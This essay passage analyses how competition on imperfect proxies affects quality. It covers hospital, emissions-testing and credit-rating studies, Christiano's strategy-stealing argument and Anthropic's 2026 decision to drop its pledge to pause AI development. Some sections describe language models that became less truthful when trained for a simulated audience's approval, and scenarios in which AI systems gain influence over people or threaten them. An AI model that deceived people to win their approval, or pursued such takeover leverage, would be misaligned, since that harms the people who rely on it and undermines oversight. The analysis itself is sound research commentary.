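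The proof of the first of these conclusions has a gap. Suppose two loan officers have equal ability, but one has a v of 6 and the other a v of 6.25. The best bonus is 6 for both, but the second checks more carefully and is worth 3 more to her employer. If competing employers passed that 3 on to her, they would offer two contracts with the same bonus and fixed pay of 72 and 75, and everybody would take the 75. The gap comes from the assumption that a worker who takes somebody else's contract gets fixed pay based on her own value to the employer.

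To attract only the more motivated officer, an employer would have to offer a lower bonus with higher fixed pay, which the other officer likes less. With these numbers the bonus would fall to 4, provided that the more motivated officers were rare enough for the market to reach equilibrium. Competition would still distort effort, but towards checking. Competition therefore raises bonuses when employers want able workers, but not when they want conscientious ones.

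### What kind of controller the sole employer is

The sole employer in this model wants profit. When it does less damage than competing employers, that is because low bonuses happen to be a cheap way to pay able workers less. A controller that wanted the largest total would set the bonus at 6 for everyone and lose nothing, while one that wanted as many loans as possible would set it far higher.

The comparison also depends on adding profits and payoffs together. The totals are almost equal, at 101.9 per officer under the sole employer and 100.5 under perfect competition. But hardly any officers would choose the sole employer, even though it produces less drift, because ordinary officers get 60 from it and 96 from competing employers, and able officers get 71 and 114.

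Neither total includes the effects on borrowers and taxpayers. If each unit of checking also saved them 1, the best bonus would fall from 6 to 5.5, which is what the sole employer already pays its ordinary officers. The employer would have set the right bonus without considering the public. If each unit saved the public more than 1, even the sole employer's bonuses would be too high.

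## Evidence from hospitals, vehicle inspections, credit ratings and language models

In the models so far, rivals can make proxy drift worse, leave it unchanged or reduce it. To measure their effect in practice, a study has to compare actors who work to the same proxy but face different amounts of competition. If they all face the same amount, researchers can't separate the damage caused by having rivals from the damage caused by the reward itself.

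English hospitals offer an unusually good comparison, because governments made them compete under two different sets of rules about fifteen years apart.

### Hospitals that competed on price

Before 1991, local health authorities in England both funded and ran hospitals. The government then made hospitals independent public bodies, and the authorities bought treatment from them, negotiating over price and waiting times. A hospital with several others nearby could now lose contracts to its neighbours.

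The buyers could see prices and waiting lists, but they knew very little about the quality of care. The government did not publish hospitals' heart-attack death rates for this period until 1999. A hospital manager in 1993 was therefore in much the same position as the teacher whose pupils are tested in one subject but not another.

Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, used deaths after heart attacks to measure the aspects of hospital care that buyers couldn't see. They found that competition shortened waiting times but raised the death rate.

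Their comparison uses both place and time. In the working-paper version, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) measured competition in three ways, all based on the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. They followed hospitals from 1991 to 1999. Ministers promoted competition at first, played it down from 1996 and actively discouraged it after 1997. The gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995, when competition was at its height. Sicker patients in city hospitals would not alone obviously explain why the gap followed government policy.

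Better technology was reducing heart-attack deaths at the time, by 7% according to the trade publication Hospital Healthcare. Over the whole period, the extra deaths associated with competition more than cancelled this improvement.

This is good evidence that rivals added to the drift. Every hospital had some reason to shorten its waiting list, but those with more rivals gave up more of what the buyers couldn't see. We can't tell from this evidence whether relative reward itself was the cause, because hospitals with rivals also had more contracts to lose for each extra week of waiting. A lone hospital might have done the same if the government had fined it heavily enough for delays.

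Propper and colleagues also point out that overall quality could have gone up. Heart-attack patients arrive as emergencies and don't choose their hospital, so hospitals may have moved resources from them to patients who do. The study didn't measure how well those patients fared after treatment.

### Hospitals that competed at a fixed price

In 2006 another government brought competition back with different rules. It set a price for each treatment, so hospitals could no longer win patients by charging less. Family doctors had to offer a choice of five hospitals to anyone who needed planned treatment.

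In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011) studied the effects of competition between hospitals. They measured how concentrated each hospital's market was by squaring every hospital's percentage share of the patients and adding up the squares. The total is 10,000 if one hospital treats every patient, 5,000 if two hospitals have equal shares, and 2,500 if four do, so a lower total means more competition.

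The researchers predicted where patients would go from factors such as distance and hospital size, and calculated market concentration from those predictions rather than from actual patient shares. An excellent hospital attracts patients from a wide area, which changes how competitive its market looks, so if the researchers had used actual shares, they would have mistaken an effect of quality for a cause of it.

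They compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. For heart attacks they dropped hospitals with fewer than 150 cases a year, which left 130 in 2003 and 121 in 2007. A hospital whose market was 10% less concentrated (4,500 instead of 5,000, for example) had a heart-attack death rate 2.46% lower after the reform. The average death rate was 13.2%, so this is about one fewer death per 300 patients.

Deaths within 30 days also fell when Gaynor and colleagues included those outside hospital, which suggests that hospitals didn't produce the result by sending dying patients home sooner. Deaths from all other causes fell too, though by a smaller proportion. Patients spent less time in hospital, and spending didn't rise.

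A placebo test supports the conclusion that the reform was responsible. When Gaynor and colleagues ran the same analysis on 2001 and 2003, as if the reform had happened between those years, they found no effect. A second study, *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), also found that heart-attack deaths fell faster in more competitive areas after 2006. The two studies imply similar effects of roughly 0.3 percentage points a year for a typical difference in competition.

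The result for heart-attack deaths in hospital depends on controls for patients' age and sex, staffing and local health. Without them, a market that is 10% less concentrated is associated with a death rate only 1.1% lower, which is not statistically significant. The effects on deaths in any location and on deaths from all causes remain significant without these controls.

Another possible explanation is that a national heart disease programme, begun in 2000, reduced deaths at the same time. *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* (Bevan and Skellern, 2011) reports that when Gaynor and colleagues accounted for the programme's main treatments, the estimated benefit of competition increased. The most important of these treatments, clot-dissolving drugs, had spread mainly in rural areas, where hospitals had little competition. Estimates that ignored the programme had therefore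 understated the effect of competition.

### Why the effect changed sign

Economic theory gives some support to the idea that fixed prices turned a harmful kind of competition into a useful one. A hospital that can't cut its price has to attract patients in some other way, and better care is an obvious choice if patients can judge quality even roughly.

But much else had changed between the two periods, as Bevan and Skellern's account makes clear.

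| | Internal market, 1991–97 | Patient choice, from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Negotiated | Set by the government |
| Who chose the hospital for planned treatment | Mostly health authorities and some family doctors | Patients, with their doctors |
| Public information on quality | Very little | Waiting times, infection rates and death rates, from 2007 |
| Outside inspection of quality | None | Regular |
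| Surpluses | Hospitals could not keep them | The best-rated hospitals could |
| Health service funding | Slow growth | About 5% growth a year |

Any of these differences might have contributed, and two periods aren't enough to separate their effects. For instance, better information brings the proxy closer to the goal, and more money makes it easier to improve one service without taking staff from another.

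Patient choice was probably not essential. Bevan and Skellern describe a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that covered 2005–06, just before the government introduced patient choice. The study assumed that governments avoid closing hospitals in constituencies they might lose, so those areas have more hospitals than they otherwise would. One additional rival was associated with a 9.5% lower heart-attack death rate. Prices for planned treatment were already fixed in 2005–06. However, Bevan and Skellern suggest that freedom from the threat of closure could itself have helped hospitals in those constituencies.

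The theory also requires the fixed price to exceed the cost of treating one more patient. Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 operations a year and receives £6,000 for each, while each extra patient costs £5,000 to treat. Improving the care would cost £100 per patient, or £100,000 in total. The improvement would attract 20 more patients if the hospital has no rivals nearby, and 200 if it has several. Without rivals, the hospital would earn another £20,000, which doesn't cover the improvement, but with rivals it would earn another £200,000 and so would go ahead.

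Now suppose that each extra patient costs £6,500, so that a hospital loses £500 on each one. The same drop in quality drives 20 patients away from the lone hospital, saving it £10,000, and 200 away from the hospital with rivals, saving it £100,000. Competition now gives hospitals a stronger reason to provide worse care, even though the price is fixed and patients respond to quality.

Something like this seems to have happened after 2006. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS*, studied planned operations, for which patients could choose a hospital. Public hospitals with more rivals reduced the quality of hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer for them. The quality of heart bypass operations didn't change. Moscelli and colleagues think this was probably because hospitals lost more at the fixed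 prices on hip and knee replacements than on bypasses.

This result comes from the same reform that seems to have reduced deaths from heart attacks. Competition at fixed prices therefore doesn't always improve quality, and whether it does appears to depend on the price of each treatment. American evidence is also mixed. Gaynor and colleagues review several studies of Medicare, the American government's insurance scheme for older people, which pays hospitals fixed prices. Most found that competition reduced heart-attack deaths, but one in Los Angeles found the reverse.

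Another problem with using heart-attack deaths is that they are also a proxy. Mordoh (2011), in *Critical Review of the Quality and Competition Measures and Indentification Strategies*, explains that they are popular because they are fairly common, hard to conceal and routinely recorded, and because hospitals have less opportunity to turn away difficult patients in an emergency. Managers also have little reason to manipulate the number to win patients, since nobody chooses a hospital for its heart-attack care.

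Ambulances generally take heart-attack patients to the nearest suitable hospital, so it isn't obvious why competition for hip patients should save them. Competition might make managers run the whole hospital better, but Bevan and Skellern note that it could just as plausibly take managers' attention away from emergencies. Mordoh criticizes the research for relying on correlations between heart-attack deaths and other outcomes without explaining what produces them.

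These correlations can be weak. Gaynor and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.2 between heart-attack deaths and deaths from all causes. Bevan and Skellern found no significant relationship between hospitals' overall death rates and patients' reports of how much hernia and hip operations had helped them. They therefore conclude from the 2006 studies only that choice for planned surgery didn't damage care elsewhere in the hospital. A journal editor writing for the Health Foundation, a British health charity, thought competition had at best a marginal benefit that didn't justify the phrase "death by market power".

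Even on this modest reading, the English evidence counts against the claim that competition on an imperfect proxy must make actors neglect what they aren't rewarded for. Hospitals with more rivals faced more pressure to attract patients for planned surgery, but their emergency care didn't get worse and may well have improved.

### When the customer wants a lenient answer

Patients want to get better, so a hospital that competes for them has at least some reason to treat them well. Car owners who need an emissions certificate, by contrast, mostly want to pass. Many governments leave these tests to private garages, which are supposed to protect the public from exhaust pollution but depend on the car owners for business.

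*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 American garages. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which suggests that they passed more cars because owners could easily punish an honest garage by going to another one next time.

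The comparison is between garages that do the same job but face different numbers of rivals, so it bears directly on what competition adds. A garage with no rivals also pleases customers by passing their cars, but it is less likely to lose them if it fails the cars. The main weakness is that the number of rivals was not randomly assigned. Garages cluster where traffic is heavy, and the cars and owners there may differ in ways the records don't show. A high pass rate is also only indirect evidence of leniency, because some areas have cleaner cars.

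Restricting prices didn't protect the public here, and Bennett and colleagues argue that competition is especially likely to encourage this kind of misconduct when garages have little freedom to compete on price. A hospital that can't offer a lower price may offer better care, and a garage in the same position may offer an easier test. Both give customers more of what they want, which is roughly what the service is meant to provide in the hospital's case but not in the garage's.

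Credit ratings have a similar problem. A company that borrows by selling bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. The company wants a high rating, while the investors who rely on the rating want an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business for decades before Fitch became a serious competitor.

*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries in which Fitch's market share grew by different amounts. Where Fitch was stronger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also agreed less closely with the interest rates investors demanded and became worse at predicting which companies would default. The last two findings matter because higher ratings alone might have meant that companies had become safer.

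Companies had been paying for their own ratings long before Fitch grew, so the study comes close to isolating the effect of an extra rival. But Fitch didn't gain its customers at random. If it grew fastest in industries that differed in some other way, those differences could explain the result. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question with controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no evidence that competition inflated ratings. The harm from Fitch's growth is therefore much less certain than Becker and Milbourn's results alone suggest.

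Competition from an agency paid by investors seems to have had the opposite effect. Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, found that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began to rate it too. Egan-Jones had nothing to gain by rating the company too favorably, and investors could compare the two ratings. A new competitor's effect on incumbents may depend a great deal on whom it has to please.

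Neither credit ratings nor vehicle inspections show what a monopolist would do, because the ratings market went from two serious competitors to three and most garages already had some competition.

### Language models trained on an audience's choices

The most direct attempt to test Alexander's argument in artificial intelligence is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which takes its name from his essay. El and Zou trained language models to win customers, votes and likes from simulated people, then checked whether the models had become less honest.

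The language model experiments used two small models with about eight billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to be persuasive but stay true to the source.

For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, training went as follows.

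1. The model wrote two versions of the message.
2. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 characters, many of them from films. (One was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.) Each character gave its thoughts on the two versions and chose one.
3. El and Zou trained the model to produce the version that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning that had led to it. This is rejection fine-tuning, or RFT.
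4. In a second method, text feedback or TFB, they also trained the model to predict what the characters had thought.

They then tested the models on 1,024 new items for each job. In nearly every case, the simulated audience chose the trained model's message over the original model's more often than not, up to 57.5% of the time. The "6.3% increase in sales" in the abstract means that the audience chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time.

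El and Zou used five probes to look for harm. Each probe was a question that a larger model, GPT-4o, answered about individual messages. The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

| Probe | Qwen before | Qwen RFT | Qwen TFB | Llama before | Llama RFT | Llama TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
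| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The rates rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original. The most striking figure in the abstract, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. Llama's rate on the same probe fell by 28.9% with the same training method, although audiences liked its posts more than before.

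Some of the other pairs of figures in the abstract combine different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama after RFT, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation paired with it comes from Llama after TFB. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The social media figures all come from one run.

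Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. On a rough calculation that treats the messages before and after training as separate random samples, Qwen's increase from 17 posts to 49 is far too large to be chance. The increase in its misleading sales pitches, from about 9 to 15, could easily be chance, and so could each of the increases in populism. Eighteen of the 20 changes go in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect, but it is weaker than it appears because both training methods are compared with the same starting figure. If that figure happens to be low, both methods will seem to have caused harm.

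In a second experiment, El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The untrained models had not yet been trained on either audience, so their rates should differ between the experiments only by chance. Qwen's starting rate of disinformation on social media was 1.66% in one and 2.70% in the other, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. Llama's apparent improvement after training is only slightly larger than the difference between its two starting rates.

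With the new audience, harm increased in 13 of the 20 comparisons. Populism and misrepresentation still rose, by an average of 19% and 18%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The models' gains in popularity were mostly larger than before, so winning more approval didn't consistently require more harm. Qwen trained with text feedback again reached 4.79% on social media disinformation, so this result seems solid for that model and method.

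The probes also measure less than their names suggest. Both disinformation probes check whether the message contains a number that isn't in the source. They catch a post that raises the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but they would also flag a correct figure that came from the model's training data, and would miss a false story with no numbers in it. The populism probe looks for phrases such as "fight for the people", which a candidate might use sincerely. El and Zou compared 20 of GPT-4o's answers on each probe with human judgements and found good agreement on most probes. But samples this small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent, which would matter because the measured rates are only a few per cent.

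The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, at least for sales. El and Zou showed 49 pairs of pitches to 38 participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 56.2% of their choices. This supports using simulated customers to study what sells, but it doesn't test whether training on real people's choices would make a model less honest. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims. The simulated shoppers saw only the pitches and never received a product to compare with them.

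A more serious problem with using the experiment as evidence about competition is that it never varies the level of competition. During training, the two messages come from the same model, and the better-liked one becomes the example to follow. No other firm gains when this one loses, and no opponent learns and responds. A company with no competitors could use the same procedure to improve its advertisements. Developers also train ordinary chatbots on people's choices between two answers, as described earlier, and those answers aren't considered rivals.

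The choice between two messages resembles a contest in that the audience has to pick one and can't reject both. But El and Zou could probably have obtained similar training examples by asking each character to rate the messages separately and keeping the one with the higher rating. Their results are therefore evidence that training a model for an uninformed audience's approval can make it less truthful. The experiment could not detect whether rivals make this worse, so it does not support El and Zou's phrase "race to the bottom".

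An experiment could separate the two by training copies of one model in different markets. One copy would be the only seller, and customers could buy from it or keep their money. Another would sell against a rival that never changes, and a third against a rival that is also learning. Each copy would earn the same amount per sale, face the same customers and have the same amount of training. If the lone seller became just as dishonest as the others, approval alone would explain the drift. The lone agent in the earlier contest model also drifted, which suggests this is quite possible.

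It would also help to vary what customers can find out. If they could inspect the product after buying it and switch sellers the next time, a rival might offer them a better alternative, and the most competitive market could be the most honest one.

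## Whether one competitor can hold to the goal alone

An honest seller can do well where customers inspect what they bought and go elsewhere if it disappoints them. Alexander's coffee drinkers can't do that, because they don't know about the pesticide. His fifth premise is that no grower can stop the drift alone. If a grower refuses to spray, his neighbours go on spraying and he loses his buyers. But his failure to change what his neighbours do doesn't imply that he will lose his buyers. If he stayed in business, he would at least keep his own customers healthy.

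### A hold-out and one rival

The contest model from earlier can measure both effects. Two actors divide a prize of 2 in proportion to x, the share of effort each puts into what the proxy measures, and r and g are both 1. Suppose one of them, the hold-out, stays at x = 0.5, where the goal's value is highest, whatever the other does. The rival then chooses its own x to maximise

4x(1 − x) + 2x/(x + 0.5).

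The best choice satisfies 4(2x − 1) = 1/(x + 0.5)², which gives x ≈ 0.603, so the hold-out keeps 0.5/1.103, or 45%, of the prize.

When both actors drifted, each chose 0.604, so the hold-out's refusal to drift has almost no effect on its rival, as expected from premise 5. But refusing lowers the hold-out's total payoff only slightly, from 1.96 to 1.91.

Selection makes a hold-out's prospects much worse. Suppose half of a population are hold-outs with a proxy score of 0.5, half are rivals with a score of 0.603, and nobody ever changes. If each type grows in proportion to its score, the ratio of rivals to hold-outs rises by 20.6% every round. But customers who can see the goal might pay the hold-outs extra, which would let the hold-outs grow as if their scores were higher.

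| Premium paid to hold-outs | Hold-outs after 10 rounds | Hold-outs after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% |
| 10% | 28% | 14% |
| 20.6% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 68% | 82% |

A premium of about 21% cancels the disadvantage. A smaller premium only delays the decline, because the remaining disadvantage compounds. If only a quarter of customers could see the goal, they would have to pay 82% extra to raise the average premium to the required level.

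Those customers could also protect the hold-outs by refusing to buy from anyone else. If a tenth of coffee drinkers bought only unsprayed coffee, and could tell which it was, growers who don't spray would keep about a tenth of the market however fast the others took over the rest, though this would not stop the drift in the rest of the market.

### Room to lose

In the growth model, competitors that hold to the goal disappear because they grow more slowly than their rivals, whereas a real business fails when it can't pay its bills.

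The hold-out in the two-actor contest receives 0.907 in prize money each round, and would receive 1 if it matched its rival. If its running costs are 0.9 a round, it can continue indefinitely while the rival gets richer. If its costs are 0.95, it loses 0.043 a round, and savings of 1 last 23 rounds. If its costs are 1 and it has no savings, it fails at once.

Spare resources and market power both give a competitor this kind of room. A café with the only good site in town can charge more than its costs and spend some of the profit on better coffee. Under perfect competition, firms have no such profit to spend. Many firms sell an identical product, new ones can enter freely, and buyers are fully informed about products and prices, so the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit.

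A competitor that can afford to give up income for the goal may not always be able to, though. A rival can invest its extra income in taking that competitor's customers, and the café's owner may sell to somebody who would rather keep the money.

A hold-out also lasts longer if serving the goal puts it at only a small disadvantage. If hold-outs grew only 1% more slowly than their rivals, they would still be 48% of the population after ten rounds and a third of it after 70. We therefore can't infer much about survival from the word "alone" in premise 5 until we know how large the disadvantage is, how much room the hold-out has and what its customers can see.

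### Two replies to Alexander

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, objects that the world doesn't look the way Alexander's argument implies. People don't regularly find poison in their coffee, local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, and most people don't die of cancer. He thinks people who despair about these traps assume that competition is effectively perfect, so that everyone must make any sacrifice that gives them an advantage. If competition is weaker, an actor who refuses such a sacrifice may do a little worse and carry on. This contradicts premise 4, that the others must imitate the winners or disappear.

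Mowshowitz also disputes premise 3, that those who sacrifice the goal win. He claims that giving up everything of value is almost never even slightly more efficient, and that people do it so that others will notice, though he says he hasn't yet justified this claim. If so, a hold-out loses only the approval of people who admire the sacrifice. Even if he is right about the motive, that approval can be worth a lot. The junior lawyers, for instance, worked inefficiently long hours because the partners who decided on promotions were watching.

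Mowshowitz's examples of good outcomes are reasonable evidence against total drift, but they don't show that lone hold-outs produced them. Food laws, for example, help keep poison out of coffee. He mentions that America has long complained about how little its allies spend on defence, but those allies could spend so little partly because America had promised to defend them. He ends by asking why things go well so often, and he concedes that they would not against a superintelligent machine or another very strong optimiser.

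José Luis Ricón, in his reply on the blog Nintil, puts more weight on people's motives. He thinks much of the problem goes away if we assume people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. He points out that real prisoners often cooperate when researchers have them play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate.

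We can check the figure with one of Alexander's own examples. A lake has 1,000 fish farms, and each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month. A farmer who installs a filter alone saves himself $1 and the other farmers $999. If he values each of their dollars at five cents, their savings are worth about $50 to him, far less than the $299 he loses. The filter would be worthwhile only if he valued their dollars at about 30 cents each. At five cents, he will give up a dollar only if the others gain at least $20.

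Ricón's solution for the lake is a contract that binds nobody until every farmer has signed. He thus accepts that one farmer can't clean the lake alone, but denies that only a single controlling agent could do it. So he disagrees more with the conclusion Alexander draws from premise 5 than with the premise itself.

He has a stronger argument about the coffee growers, which is that buyers may eventually find out. A patient grower would then see that spraying is a bad bargain. Suppose that spraying raises his income from 100 to 121 a season, and that each season there is a probability q that his buyers discover the pesticide and leave for good. Let δ be how much he values a unit of income next season compared with one now. Honesty pays better if

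q > 0.21 × (1 − δ)/δ.

If δ is 0.9, a 2.3% chance of discovery each season is enough to keep him honest. If he is desperate for money and δ is 0.5, the chance has to be 21%.

This works only if buyers can connect the harm to the grower. When an exporter mixes beans from fifty plantations, an honest grower gains no reputation for honesty, and he is ruined along with the rest if buyers discover the harm. Ricón admits that growers differ in patience and that suing poor farmers in another country is difficult. He expects laws and courts in rich countries to deal with such cases easily, but a hold-out cannot provide those alone either.

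Ricón also denies that selection is as powerful as premise 4 implies. He argues that evolution has no way to anticipate a disaster, while people can notice a trap, learn from one another and change course. That is a fair objection to treating firms like genes. But the grower in Alexander's example already sees the trap, and with foresight he may only learn sooner that he will have to spray.

### Competing now and serving the goal later

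A competitor could avoid a hold-out's losses by competing as hard as anyone while keeping its goal in mind, then spending its winnings on that goal once it is safe.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers this idea in a contest between people and AI systems whose goals people don't share. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can decide later how to use. For instance, if the AI systems held 1% of the world's resources, people could divide the other 99% among 99 groups, each as well equipped as the systems. If every group then did as well as the systems, people would end up with about 99% of the influence.

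The name comes from a proof about board games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

If the assumption holds, competition changes what people do for a while but doesn't select against their goal. The same practices would win for everyone, so people who care about the goal could adopt them too. In the contest, such an actor would choose 0.604 like its rival, keep half the prize, and still have something to spend on the goal at the end.

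But many goals can't be postponed. If a school drills its pupils for ten years to drive out its competitors and then brings back the novels, it has failed the children it taught in those years. The method suits a goal such as building up a fund for future research much better than it suits teaching or selling safe coffee.

Christiano offers the assumption for use in argument, and he lists many ways it could fail. One is that people may not know how to build AI systems that reliably pursue what they want, in which case they could not safely copy the strategy that other systems are using. Another is that people are physically fragile. An AI system could threaten to make the Earth uninhabitable, and the same threat from people might not work against a machine that can survive without air or food.

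People also care about the present, so they won't save everything for later. Christiano thinks this may give the AI systems a one-time advantage without changing how the contest works. That is right if people set aside a fixed amount for the present and invest the rest as single-mindedly as their rivals do. If two investors start with equal wealth and earn the same returns, but one gives away a fifth of her money on the first day, she will always have 44% of their combined wealth. If she instead gives away 2% of what she has every year, she will have 27% after 50 years, and her share will keep falling.

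Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, objected in the comments on Christiano's post that even a one-time loss could cost people much of what the future might hold. He also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. He argued that an AI system that deferred to its user's mistakes would fall behind one with no user to obey. Christiano replied that the user needn't understand the strategy. Instead of telling the system to start a car company, the user could tell it to make money and make sure that the user stays in control of it. Dai was not persuaded, and the reply answers his objection only if the system can work out what staying in control means in situations the user has never imagined.

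During the discussion, Christiano added to his list a failure in which some people may hand their resources to an AI system that seems like a good idea at the time. This would advance the system's goals more than if those people had dropped out of the contest.

A competitor may also be able to copy its rival's strategy but prefer not to. Suppose two powers can each launch an attack with a 60% chance of winning control of the world and a 40% chance of destroying it. If neither attacks, each has an even chance of gaining control peacefully. The reckless power values its own control at 10 and everything else at 0, so it prefers attacking, worth 6, to waiting, worth 5. The other power also values its own control at 10, but it values a world run by its rival at 7 and a destroyed world at 0. If it moves first, attacking is worth 6 to it, waiting to be attacked is worth 4.2, and conceding at once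 is worth 7. It therefore concedes, even though it has the same weapon as its rival, because it cares more about what the weapon would destroy.

### Spreading first, in space

Carl Shulman has made a related argument about a contest lasting billions of years. He imagines two civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Locusts might seem certain to win nearly everything, since they devote no resources to happiness.

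Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as fast as the Locusts. Both would send out machines that travel to a star, build copies of themselves there and send those on. These machines need engines, factories and an enormous store of technical information anyway. An added instruction to create happy lives after the colonisation is over would take up perhaps a billionth of that store, and might slow the machines by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would then fall a hundredth of a light-year behind. Accidents such as a meteorite strike would matter far more.

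The universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach, so Shulman concludes that the race will end and that selection has only a limited time to work. If the race went on for ever, even a tiny disadvantage would eventually be decisive. Over a trillion trillion light-years, the same delay would let the Locusts surround their rivals and take almost everything beyond them.

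The Eudaimonians would have to behave like Locusts at first. They would dismantle a solar system if doing so made the machines at the frontier noticeably faster, because they would then have more resources to turn into happy lives later. As the reachable universe filled up, they would gain less and less from speed and could stop. The economist Robin Hanson commented that this strategy takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that designers may find it easier to program self-control into a machine than to find a person who has it.

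He also expects the goal to stay intact during the journey, because computers can compare spare copies of an instruction and correct errors far better than living things can. This matters because a single lineage that lost the instruction and grew a little faster as a result could spread at the others' expense.

The argument depends on the colonists being able to keep what they take. If colonies had to defend themselves forever, the competition would continue after the last galaxy was taken, and any resources a colony used for happiness would weaken its defences. Shulman thinks that the distances between stars would make attack difficult, and that a colony could at least use up its resources quickly on what it valued.

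Competitors on Earth rarely have such a finish line. A firm that wins its market this year faces new entrants the next, so it may never get to turn to its goal. Its staff can also change in the meantime. Under the kind of selection described earlier, people who compete on a proxy for twenty years pass on the practices that won, and possibly their motives. A firm has no equivalent of the protected file in which Shulman's machines keep their goal.

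### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause AI development under certain conditions. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

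Anthropic had promised to make its own models acceptably safe whatever other developers did, but a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, attributes the change to a "collective action problem", since the total risk depends on all developers. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive, who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

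The company's first claim, that pausing alone wouldn't slow the others, is premise 5, and the hold-out in the contest had just as little effect on its rival. Its second claim, that it must stay near the front to do any good later, is a form of strategy-stealing and has the same weaknesses. The race may have no finish, and if the danger comes from the race itself, a company that stays in it to gain influence adds to the danger in the meantime.

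How much a pause would harm a company is also uncertain. Anthropic writes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so the new policy rests on a forecast. A company with loyal customers and plenty of money might survive a short pause, but would be much less likely to survive a long one in a field where each generation of models quickly replaces the last.

PC Gamer called the pledge the company's "defining safety promise" in its headline, and its criticism has some force even if one accepts the company's reasoning about competition. A promise to pause is easy to keep until it requires a pause. If a company drops the promise because a pause looks likely, the promise offered outsiders less protection than they thought. Semafor reports that a board member defended the more flexible system as better than tying the company "to the mast". The phrase comes from the story of Odysseus,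 who had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause development whenever it saw fit, even where the policy didn't require it. This leaves the decision to whoever runs the company at the time, when pressure from rivals may be strongest. Later that month the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees it, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Outsiders may learn more about the risks the company is taking, but a review can't require it to stop.

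The company hasn't given up the whole goal. Its July policy sets out what it will do whatever its rivals do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends for everyone. The gap between its own plans and its recommendations is wider for models that could replace the few experts able to develop new weapons of this kind. It recommends that every developer of such models be able to resist even well-resourced attackers. But it promises only to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, and to advise governments on the threats. This looks like the partial drift in the contest, where an actor keeps up the parts of the goal it can keep while still competing.

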